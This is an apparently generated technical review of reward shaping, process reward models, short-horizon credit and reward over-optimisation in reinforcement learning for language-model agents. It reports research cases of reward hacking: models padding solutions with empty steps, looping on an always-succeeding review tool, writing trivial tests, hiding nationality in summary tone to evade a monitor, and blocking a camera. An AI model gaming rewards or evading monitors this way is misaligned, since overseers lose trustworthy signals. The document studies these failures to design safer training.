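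In the mug example with λ = 0.25, putting the cold mug on the table earns 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.125 under the plain difference. An agent that tries to heat the mug earns 1.175 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails and ends with the cold mug in hand. Trying to heat the mug therefore earns more on average than putting it down cold only if the agent succeeds in at least 11% of its attempts, the same threshold as when the teacher signal was the final score itself. Because the differences telescope, the agent no longer gains reward from loops and delays, but it can still gain from a wrong final score, though a small λ limits that gain.

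The theorem also doesn't cover bonuses that are not differences. Wang and colleagues observe that even a one-time bonus for a milestone, such as picking up a key, can change which attempts the agent prefers. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that are not differences. They also prove a partial converse, that without further knowledge of the task, only differences are safe to add in every case. Bahrpeyma stresses that other forms can be safe in tasks with a suitable structure.

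Rewards that are unsafe in general can still be useful. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, reports that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used direct rewards without the guarantee. Wang and colleagues had a language model write bonuses for a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. After up to three rounds of revision, agents succeeded in 97.6% of attempts, compared with 2.3% without shaping. The revisions included a check for attempts that earned a high training reward while the success rate stayed below 20%. A designer who gives up the guarantee has to run this kind of check.

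### Scores that change during training

The theorem assumes a fixed Φ, but a predictor of success becomes outdated as the policy improves, and the team may retrain it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives changes over time if each step uses the right pair of scores:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here Φₖ is the version of the potential in use when the agent leaves s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the version in use when it arrives at s′. Suppose the team updates the predictor during an attempt, and the score for holding the cold mug rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If the agent gained 0.3 on arrival and then loses 0.5 on leaving, the two no longer cancel, and the attempt carries a penalty of 0.2 unrelated to what the agent did. The correct pairing uses the same number for arrival and departure. The final potential must still be zero.

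Rescoring a whole stored attempt with the new predictor is consistent, as Bahrpeyma explains, because the result is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. If only the state reached at each step is rescored, the intermediate scores no longer cancel.

A score that depends on the policy is harder to handle. Bahrpeyma points out that the guarantee then holds only for an enlarged problem in which the situation includes the learner's parameters, not for the original task. Suppose the team retrains the predictor until it is exact for each new policy. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time starts with a score of 0.05, so its average shaped return is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time also averages 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. The progress differences are still useful feedback on individual steps, but the average shaped return can't be used to tell which policy is better.

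Hindsight scores, such as those JEV gives after reading the whole trajectory, have a related problem. Their differences still add up to the final score minus the score of the starting situation, but that starting score can depend on what the agent did later, so it isn't the same for every attempt.

### Process rewards on mathematics problems

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison of these reward rules in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using written solutions rather than agents. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems with PPO, which credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. The true task reward, a check of the final answer, had a weight of 5. A process reward model, trained on hard labels from eight continuations, scored each step with a weight of 1.

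The table gives accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, when the model writes its most likely answer.

| Reward in training | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 24.90 |
| Success reward alone | 30.58 |
| Success + a predictor's score for the whole solution | 30.57 |
| Success + raw step scores | 11.16 (after one epoch) |
| Success + normalised step scores | 29.66 (after two epochs), 12.36 (after five) |
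| Success + Clip | 30.30 |
| Success + Delta | 30.68 |
| Success + Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

Rewarding raw step scores cut accuracy to less than half the starting model's within one pass through the training data. The model learned to pad its solutions with steps containing a single word or an emoji. In one solution that Gao and colleagues print, the process reward model scores five short steps between 0.93 and 0.98, and the empty steps that follow, such as "Step nothing", between 0.12 and 0.20. Even these low scores add to the total reward. At 0.13 each, 39 empty steps add more than the reward of 5 for a correct answer, and the total for this solution reached 146.

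The Clip rule removes the payment for padding by subtracting a threshold η from each score and capping the result at zero:

reward for step k = min(Φₖ − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, the reward is 0 for a step scoring 0.95 and −0.77 for an empty step scoring 0.13. The total reward from a solution's steps can therefore never be positive, and each bad step lowers it.

Delta uses differences, but in the opposite direction to a progress difference. For a solution of K steps,

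reward for step k = Φₖ − Φₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1

The second-to-last step receives its own score, Φ_{K−1}, and the last step receives only the success reward. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their rewards are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. This looks perverse, because the second step earns more when the third is worse. But PPO credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that point on, and this sum telescopes as well:

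return from step k = Φₖ + success reward

The second step gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is its own score. The scores of later steps cancel out, so padding can't raise the return of any earlier step, and the predictor never contributes more than 1 to any step's return. Delta therefore trains each step on its own score, whereas progress differences summed from that step onward would give the last score minus the score before the step. The theorem does not cover Delta, because the total for the whole solution includes the score of the first step, and the policy chooses that step.

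Two common remedies for long answers, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, did not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues took a correct solution and added nonsense steps, repeated a middle step or repeated the final sentence. With the penalty, adding nonsense steps or repeating a middle step still earned a higher return than the original solution. Repeating the final sentence enough times earned a higher return than the original under either remedy.

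Changing how the score was rewarded prevented a loss of about 19 points, but the gain over success reward alone was small. The best combination added 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems, and the comparison does not account for variation between training runs. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Clip with Delta changed this accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points relative to success reward alone. When the models sampled their answers at random, all six improved, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, which suggests that the benefit is real but modest.

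### Paying for the worst step

*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes a different way to keep long solutions from collecting reward. The method, called PURE, replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum:

maximise the average of min(Φ₁, Φ₂, …, Φₙ)

A solution's value is the score of its worst step. In the padded example, the first five steps have a minimum score of 0.93, and adding an empty step that scores 0.12 lowers the solution's value to 0.12. A padding step with a high score leaves the minimum unchanged, so adding steps cannot raise the value.

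Taking the minimum score works well when scores measure whether each step is correct, because one error can invalidate a proof. It works less well when scores estimate the probability of success. An agent's chance of completing the mug task is usually lowest before it finds the mug, so the minimum may be the score of its first prefix, and heating the mug later would not change it. Using the minimum also encourages the policy to write fewer steps, and one wrongly low score can determine the value of an otherwise good solution.

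### The agent that only reviewed its slides

A recent case shows how little it takes to leave the protection of the theorem. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to research a topic and build a slide presentation by calling 14 software tools. A quality score Q between 0 and 1 combined automatic checks with ratings by a language model. The reward for each step was

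(Q after the step − Q before it) + bonus

with a bonus of 0.01 for a successful call, 0.1 for successfully finalising the presentation and −0.02 for a failed call. They describe this as potential-based shaping, which preserves the optimal policy. The quality differences do telescope, to the final quality minus the initial quality. The bonuses do not, because the agent collects one for every successful call whatever the call achieves.

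The slide-review tool reported success every time, even when there were no slides. After 200 training steps, the agent completed 95.8% of its test presentations, with an average quality of 0.72. After 300 steps, it made two useful calls and then called the review tool for the remaining 33 turns. After 1,000 steps, it called the review tool on all 35 turns, made no slides and collected a bonus of 0.01 per call, or 0.35 in total. The average training reward rose throughout the collapse, from about −0.6 around step 200 to about −0.1 after step 500.

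The quality differences alone earn a presentation of quality 0.72 at least twice as much step reward as the loop, so the loop was not the best policy under that reward. Calling the review tool was safe, however, whereas calls that build slides can fail. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute the loop to the bonus, the absence of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and groups of only two attempts. In a group of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1, so a tiny difference in favour of the safe call counts as much as a large one.

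The bonus may not have been the main cause. During training, the penalty was 2.0 for output that the system couldn't parse and 1.0 for a failed call. The highest rewards late in the run were 0.000, which Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute to successful review calls. With penalties of that size, training can favour a call that can't fail, even if it earns no reward. They recommend penalising the use of tools that only report status, or reducing the reward with each use.

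## Crediting each step over a short horizon

Potential-based shaping makes even a bad predictor safe if the final score is treated as zero, but this condition can also stop the agent from learning from a good one. Many training methods credit an action with the sum of all rewards from that action to the end of the attempt. If those rewards are changes in score and the final score is treated as zero, the sum doesn't depend on which action the agent chose.

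### Credit summed to the end

Let Φₜ be the score of the situation in which the agent chooses an action, and let the attempt end at step T. The predictor's contribution to that action's credit is

(Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ) + (Φₜ₊₂ − Φₜ₊₁) + … + (0 − Φ_{T−1}) = −Φₜ

The agent had the score Φₜ before it acted, so going to the microwave and opening a drawer get the same credit.

Equal credit for every action has no average effect on the policy. A policy-gradient update multiplies each action's credit by ∇ log π(a|s), the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make action a more probable. Averaged over the actions that the policy might take, this gives

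Σₐ π(a|s) × (−Φₜ) × ∇ log π(a|s) = −Φₜ × ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The term still has a use. Added to the true return G, it gives G − Φₜ, which is how much better the attempt went than the predictor expected, and this makes individual updates less noisy. Learners that build up value estimates one step at a time can also still get the head start described in the previous section. But when credit runs to the end of the attempt, the predictor doesn't steer the policy towards any action.

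There are two ways to change this. One is to cut off the credit after h steps:

credit = Φₜ₊ₕ − Φₜ

The second term still averages out, but the action now affects the first. The other option is to extend credit to the end of the trajectory and keep the final score, which gives Φ_T − Φₜ.

Both lose the protection of the shaping theorem, which depends on deducting the agent's whole final score when the attempt ends. With a short window, that deduction is never counted against the action that produced the gain.

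If Φ is exactly the current policy's chance of success, the average credit equals the action's true advantage for any h, because that chance stays the same on average as the policy continues to act. Increasing h then only adds noise.

With a window of one step, the credits in an attempt can sum to zero and still change the policy. In an example from *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), the score of a two-token answer goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The credits of +1 and −1 make the first token more probable and the second less probable, whereas spreading the total of zero over both would change nothing. Likewise, heating the mug and then cooling it earns +0.3 and −0.3, which teaches the agent to heat it and leave it hot. According to the paper, such an update is not guaranteed to improve the true objective.

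### True gain and error gain

To see what a wrong score does to the credit, write it as Φ = V + e, where V is the policy's true chance of success and e is the predictor's error. Then

credit = (Vₜ₊ₕ − Vₜ) + (eₜ₊ₕ − eₜ)

The first bracket is the true gain and the second is the change in the predictor's error. An error that stays the same before and after the action cancels out, but an error that the action creates is added to the reward in full.

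Suppose the agent stands beside the table with a cold mug in its hand, and its policy by now succeeds from there half the time. The predictor scores this situation correctly, at 0.50. With h = 1, two of its options compare as follows:

| Action | True value after | Error after | Score after | True gain | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the microwave | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
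| Put the cold mug on the table | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | −0.05 | +0.30 |

If the predictor overrated all three situations by another 0.1, neither credit would change. The update favours the wrong action because the difference in error gain, 0.35, is larger than the difference in true gain, 0.15.

On a long task, the true gain from each step is small. If the chance of success rises from 0.05 to 1 over 30 steps, the average gain is about 0.03 per step, so an action that causes a prediction error of 0.05 can outweigh a typical useful step. The predictor therefore has to be accurate about the differences between neighbouring situations, and its average error is a poor measure of this accuracy.

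The length of the window determines which errors an action gets credit for. Suppose the table is now across the room, so the agent must walk there before putting the mug down. If the agent goes to the microwave and opens it, the scores after the first and second actions are 0.60 and 0.62. If it walks to the table and puts the cold mug down, they are 0.47 and 0.80.

| First action | Credit with h = 1 | Credit with h = 2 |
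|---|---|---|
| Go to the microwave | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Walk to the table with the cold mug | −0.03 | +0.30 |

With a one-step window, training discourages the walk, so the agent seldom reaches the place where the predictor is wrong. A two-step window also credits the walk with the mistaken reward that follows it.

Longer windows also have advantages. If the agent picks the cold mug up again within the window, the error has disappeared by the time the credit is calculated. If a predictor's score rises only once the mug is hot, going to the microwave gets no credit with h = 1 but gets its share with h = 3.

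### Keeping the final score

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the other option on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks across several applications. Their Φ is the fraction of a task's automatic acceptance checks that the current state passes, so it is not a learned predictor. The credit for a turn is the true reward plus 0.5 × (final progress − progress before the turn). Like Hu and colleagues, they keep the final score so that groups in which every attempt fails still give a training signal.

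The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs. The middle column shows results when final progress is added to the reward for the whole attempt, and the last column shows results when each turn is also credited separately.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | With final progress | With turn-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| 9 billion | 72.8 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
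| 35 billion | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.7 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from crediting progress to the turn in which it occurs. But subtracting the progress before each turn does not change the average update, as derived above, so the turn-level credit probably helps by making updates less noisy. It may also help because Ma and colleagues add it to the ordinary GRPO advantage without dividing it by a standard deviation, which changes the size of the updates.

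Discounting later rewards also shortens the horizon, but here a discount of 0.95 per turn reduced completion to 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1% for the three models. Ma and colleagues show that each extra turn then cuts by 5% the credit that earlier turns get for all rewards still to come, whatever the extra turn achieves. The models learned to use fewer turns, and the 9-billion-parameter model's success on hard tasks fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. A fixed window on the predictor's scores avoids this problem because it does not change the credit for the true task reward.

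### Measuring progress with a different policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use a one-step window for written solutions to mathematics problems. They train a process advantage verifier, which predicts how much a step changes the chance of a correct answer if a second policy, the prover, writes the rest of the solution. The effective reward for step a in situation s is

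Q_π(s, a) + α × A_μ(s, a)

Q_π is the chance that the policy in training, π, succeeds after the step. A_μ is the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before, and α is a weight.

The prover has to differ from π because π's own advantage adds nothing new. Setting μ = π gives

Q_π + α(Q_π − V_π) = (1 + α)Q_π − αV_π

V_π is the chance of success before the step. It doesn't depend on the step, so it drops out of the average update. The remaining update points in the same direction as the update from training on outcomes alone, but is larger.

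This result is about the average over many attempts and assumes exact values. When all eight attempts in a group fail, the outcome reward gives no signal, but a predictor trained on earlier attempts can still rank the steps. An accurate predictor of the policy's own success can therefore speed up learning, although it doesn't change what the policy would learn from unlimited attempts.

### Why very strong and very weak provers fail

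A prover helps only if its chance of success depends on what the policy has just written. A very weak prover fails after both good and bad steps, and a very strong one succeeds after both, so in either case the advantage is close to zero at every step.

Setlur and colleagues build a family of provers from the policy itself. A best-of-K prover makes K attempts and succeeds if at least one is correct, so its chance of success is

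Q_μ = 1 − (1 − Q_π)^K

Suppose the policy succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 10% of the time after another. The table shows how clearly each prover separates the two steps. It also shows the result for a stronger policy that succeeds 50% and 60% of the time.

| K | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference | Difference for the stronger policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
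| 4 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Retrying magnifies small differences in success probability when the policy is weak and shrinks them when it is strong, so the best prover depends on the policy. Hard labels produce the same formula, so a predictor trained on whether any of eight continuations succeeded in effect scores positions for a best-of-eight prover.

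Differences between steps are not enough, because the prover could prefer the wrong ones. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for a small update and up to a constant factor, the policy's improvement is at least

learning rate × average over situations of [variance of A_μ + average of A_μ × A_π]

The variance is taken over the steps the policy might write and measures how well the prover distinguishes between them. The second term is positive when the prover and policy agree about which steps help and negative when they disagree. The last lines of the printed proof have a minus sign before this term, but the line before them and the explanation in the text both require a plus.

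The bound does not depend on the prover's strength, so a weak prover can improve a stronger policy. In the split into true gain and error gain, any difference between the prover's prospects and the policy's counts as an error in Φ, and the error gain measures whether that error is harmful.

### Results with Gemma 2

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using the MATH benchmark. Using the scores to guide a search over partial solutions was more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome predictor. For the smallest model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When the models served as provers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than when it was its own prover.

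They then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning. With the prover's advantage added to the outcome reward, the models' final accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher than with the outcome reward alone, and they needed about a sixth as many training samples to reach the same accuracy. Gao and colleagues' best reward rule added less than two points on the same benchmark, but their models and training methods also differed, so the choice of prover may not explain the whole gap.

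The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The policies outperformed it within a few updates, but its scores remained useful. Because the prover is fixed, the correct score for a given prefix stays the same as the policy improves, whereas a predictor of the policy's own success becomes outdated. The policy can still move to prefixes that were not in the predictor's training data. Setlur and colleagues list the predictor's fitting errors as a limitation and suggest running the prover directly instead of predicting its results.

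In another experiment, the reward for each step was the prover's chance of success, Q_μ, instead of the change in that chance. The policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and got stuck there. If a prover succeeds 90% of the time before and after such a line, the line gets a reward of 0.9 when the reward is Q_μ and 0 when it is the change. With exact values for every possible step, the two rewards would give the same update, because they differ only by the prover's chance of success before the step. In practice, training samples only a few steps, and the policy settled on an easy one that was always rewarded.

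### Learned step credit for agents

Later work on agents tests parts of this idea. Ma and colleagues confirm that turn-level progress can help, but with automatic checks in place of a prover. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do use a learned model. They train a scoring model alongside the policy on pairs of better and worse attempts, and reward each action by

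β × log(probability under the scoring model / probability under the previous policy)

where β is a scaling constant. An action gets a positive reward if the scoring model considers it more likely than the previous policy did. Each action receives only its own reward, so this is a one-step credit, and it enters the update with the same weight as the outcome advantage.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method beat other reinforcement learning methods on the WebShop shopping tasks and on a box-pushing puzzle. In role-played conversations, it raised goal completion by up to 14% when the agent talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. The scoring model learns from the current policy's attempts, without a separate prover. This suggests that pooling information from many attempts is useful even without one, but the results don't test the claim about which provers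 work best.

Liu and colleagues describe their rewards as potential-based shaping that preserves the best policy. But in their proof, the rewards for an attempt sum to the estimated quality of the whole attempt, up to a constant. That sum depends on what the agent does, so the rewards preserve the best policy only if the estimate is right.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

In the methods above, the true task reward still runs back over the whole attempt. This is harmless if a program checks the result reliably. If the agent can manipulate the check, though, it can learn a long plan for doing so. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore shorten the horizon for the entire reward. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and it trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

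immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It serves the same purpose as a one-step change in Φ, except that it must not depend on what happened after the action. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer considers each step useful.

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to obtain an undeserved reward. An ordinary agent learns the first step because the second later brings a reward. Under MONA, later rewards do not count towards the first step, so the agent gains nothing by preparing the exploit. With h = 1, for example, the walk to the table with the cold mug has to be worthwhile by itself.

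Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rated the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, for instance with the same answer every time, which its code could pass easily. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. Under MONA, the reward for passing did not reach the test-writing step, and the model wrote better code despite a lower measured reward.

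In the second environment, the model made a loan decision. It first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For two applications that differed only in nationality, it wrote a favourable summary for the Welsh applicant and a doubtful one for the English applicant. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found none. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

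The third was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with one box. According to the original experiment's published data, reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of attempts after ordinary training and did the task as intended in 7.7%. After training with MONA, it exploited the camera in none and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

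### Exploits that a short horizon leaves open

MONA does not prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Putting the cold mug down when the agent is already beside the table is also a one-step exploit, and it earns a credit of 0.30 even with the shortest possible window.

The designer chooses what counts as one step. If a single action can be a whole script, that script may have the agent both walk to the table and put the mug down, and the window no longer separates the two. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

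A short window also lets the agent exploit predictor errors that build up gradually. Suppose that with each of seven actions the predictor's error grows by 0.05 and the true chance of success falls by 0.01, so each action receives a credit of 0.04. If no useful action receives more credit, the agent takes all seven, and its score rises by 0.28 while its true chance of success falls by 0.07. A one-step window blocks exploits that begin with a drop in score, such as the walk to the table, but it does not block a path on which the score rises at every step.

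In the camera environment, lengthening the window made the exploit more likely but helped the agent complete the task when approval was noisy. A longer window is not necessarily riskier or better in every task. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent looking one step ahead gets a return of 91 and one looking two steps ahead gets −91. An agent with a short window can also carry out the first half of an exploit because that half happens to earn reward, and then need only a few more steps to complete it.

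### Does approval carry the same errors?

Critics of myopic training object that approving an action involves judging its consequences. An overseer who would wrongly reward a cold mug on the table would also approve of putting it there, so judging earlier does not make the judgement more accurate, and can make it less accurate. For example, an ordinary training system can wait for the reply to an agent's email before assigning a reward, but a foresight-based overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it.

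Defenders of the method accept that the overseer's approval is sometimes wrong, but argue that ordinary training rewards the agent for finding long sequences of actions that lead to those errors, and that a short horizon removes this reward. They also expect the overseer to be more capable than the agent, for example because it has help from other AI systems, and point out that people often judge actions by rules and habits without forecasting the results.

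The horizon and the source of the approval both matter. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues kept the one-step horizon but had a frozen copy of the model finish each decision, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen model detected it and earned a high reward.

Predictors trained on outcomes can inherit flaws in the outcome check. These include process advantage verifiers, whose labels come from letting a prover finish the attempt. Real outcomes are the best labels available when the check is sound, as the Freeciv comparison suggested. But if a policy can fool the check, the predictor learns to give high scores to situations that make this possible. For example, if blocking a camera helps fool the check, the predictor treats a blocked camera as progress, and crediting steps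 over a short window rewards the agent for blocking it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the value of each situation under the best policy, and does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the value under that expert's policy. But because MONA doesn't train on outcomes, it can miss good moves that the overseer doesn't understand and so can't approve of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised leading Go players and turned out to be excellent, and which MONA would probably not have learned. They do not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits they considered detectable and fixable.

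Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera environment with a learned one. Two small classifiers estimated the probability of intended behaviour and of exploitation, and the reward was the difference between the two probabilities. Training the classifiers requires examples already labelled as exploits, which a designer may not have. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. The absence of exploits is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has little chance to discover the exploit that uses two.

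## Why the score and the true reward come apart, and how far the policy may move

A short credit window limits which of the predictor's errors an action gets credit for, but a policy can still learn to exploit the errors that remain. The risk grows as training moves the policy away from the attempts on which the predictor learned. Researchers usually measure this movement with the KL divergence,

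K = average of ln(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) over attempts τ by the trained policy

where π₀ is the starting policy and π(τ) is the probability that π produces the whole attempt τ. The unit is the nat. If the trained policy always does something that the starting policy did once in a thousand attempts, and nothing else about its behaviour changes, the divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats.

### How a rare error becomes a common one

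Suppose the predictor correctly scores 999 out of every 1,000 attempts by the starting policy. In the remaining one, the agent leaves a cold mug on the table, and the predictor scores that attempt above all the others. Tested on recorded attempts, the predictor would be 99.9% accurate. If the agent makes 1,000 new attempts and the designer keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a cold mug is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%.

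This procedure, best-of-n selection, moves the policy by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or only 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Over many updates, reinforcement learning also finds such overrated attempts, so the predictor's high accuracy on old attempts does little to prevent over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared reward accuracy with summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, for language models that summarise Reddit posts. The models were trained with three methods that learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Each trained model implies a reward for each answer. For two of the methods, the accuracy of this implied reward had little or no relation to summary quality. The third showed a weak relation, which disappeared among models of the same size. This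 evidence is indirect, because an implied reward is not a separately trained predictor.

### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a score can mislead at all. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be a policy's average return under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

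J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The flawed predictor and the true reward in the mug example are hackable as a pair, because putting the mug down cold instead of trying to heat it raises the average predicted score but lowers the success rate.

Some imperfect rewards pass the test if the set of policies is small. Skalse and colleagues consider a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen passes, because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one.

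This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen, while another cleans the attic and the bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The reward that ignores the kitchen is 1 for the first policy and 1.2 for the second, but their true values are 2 and 1.2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set contains every policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either of two plans. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then some plan is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Under each reward, some mixture of these two plans matches any other policy's return. If matching a policy takes a 60%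 share of the best plan under the first reward and 40% under the second, then a mixture with a 50% share is worse than that policy under the first reward and better under the second. This contradicts the assumption, so the two shares must be equal for every policy, and the rankings must be the same.

The result still holds when we consider only policies close to the best. A language-model agent samples its actions and gives almost every action some probability, so any informative predictor that fails to reproduce the true ranking of policies is hackable. Potential-based shaping preserves that ranking because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Adding the true reward to the score is not enough to prevent hacking. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on the sum of a reward for correct answers and an easier reward, such as one for brevity,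 and the total kept rising while correctness collapsed.

A predictor is hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, even if training never makes that change. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It doesn't distinguish useful predictors from dangerous ones, so the designer also needs to know how far training can go before the true reward falls.

### Why the true reward often rises first

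Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. This list of frequencies is its occupancy measure, η, and the return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a)

Each policy is then a point, and the possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are policies that never act at random. Each reward function is a direction in this space. If the predictor's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the first steps of training usually raise both the score and the true reward. When the policy reaches a side of the polytope, it can only continue along that side, and the direction that still raises the score may lower the true reward.

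For example, suppose a robot has ten minutes to deliver mugs. A cold mug takes one minute and a hot one takes two. Only hot mugs count towards the true reward, but the predictor gives 1 for a hot mug and 0.8 for a cold one. If the numbers of hot and cold mugs are plotted on two axes, the directions in which the true reward and the predicted reward increase fastest are 39° apart.

| Stage of training | Hot mugs | Cold mugs | Predictor's total | True reward |
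|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time limit reached | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Halfway along the limit | 1.8 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| End | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 0 |

While the robot has time to spare, it improves by delivering more hot and cold mugs. Once its time is full, each hot mug displaces two cold ones. The predictor gives those two a total of 1.6, more than it gives one hot mug, so training removes the hot mugs. If the predictor gave a cold mug 0.4, two would score less than one hot mug, and the same training would end with five hot mugs. The first half of training looks much the same in both cases, so the designer can't tell from early gains in the true reward which predictor they have.

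Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and decision trees, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how the rewards were generated, so it isn't an estimate of how often learned predictors fail. The fall was less severe for myopic agents. Karwowski and colleagues also derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, but stopping can sacrifice some true reward. For example, a robot that stops when its time is fully used delivers 3.6 hot mugs when it could deliver five.

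### The over-optimisation curve

The first measured law of over-optimisation came from experiments by Gao and colleagues in 2022, which also gave the effect its name. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It marked the answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language-model policy against each smaller model and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

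For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d), with d = √K

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the gain disappears. Setting the slope, α − β − β ln d, to zero gives the peak:

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd

The curve below uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

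| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| 30 | 5.48 | 0.82 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 |

The peak is broad, so stopping at 4 nats loses 4% of the best gain, and going on to 16 nats loses 10%. But its position is very sensitive to β. With β = 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and the best gain rises to 1.79. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β but almost the same α. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

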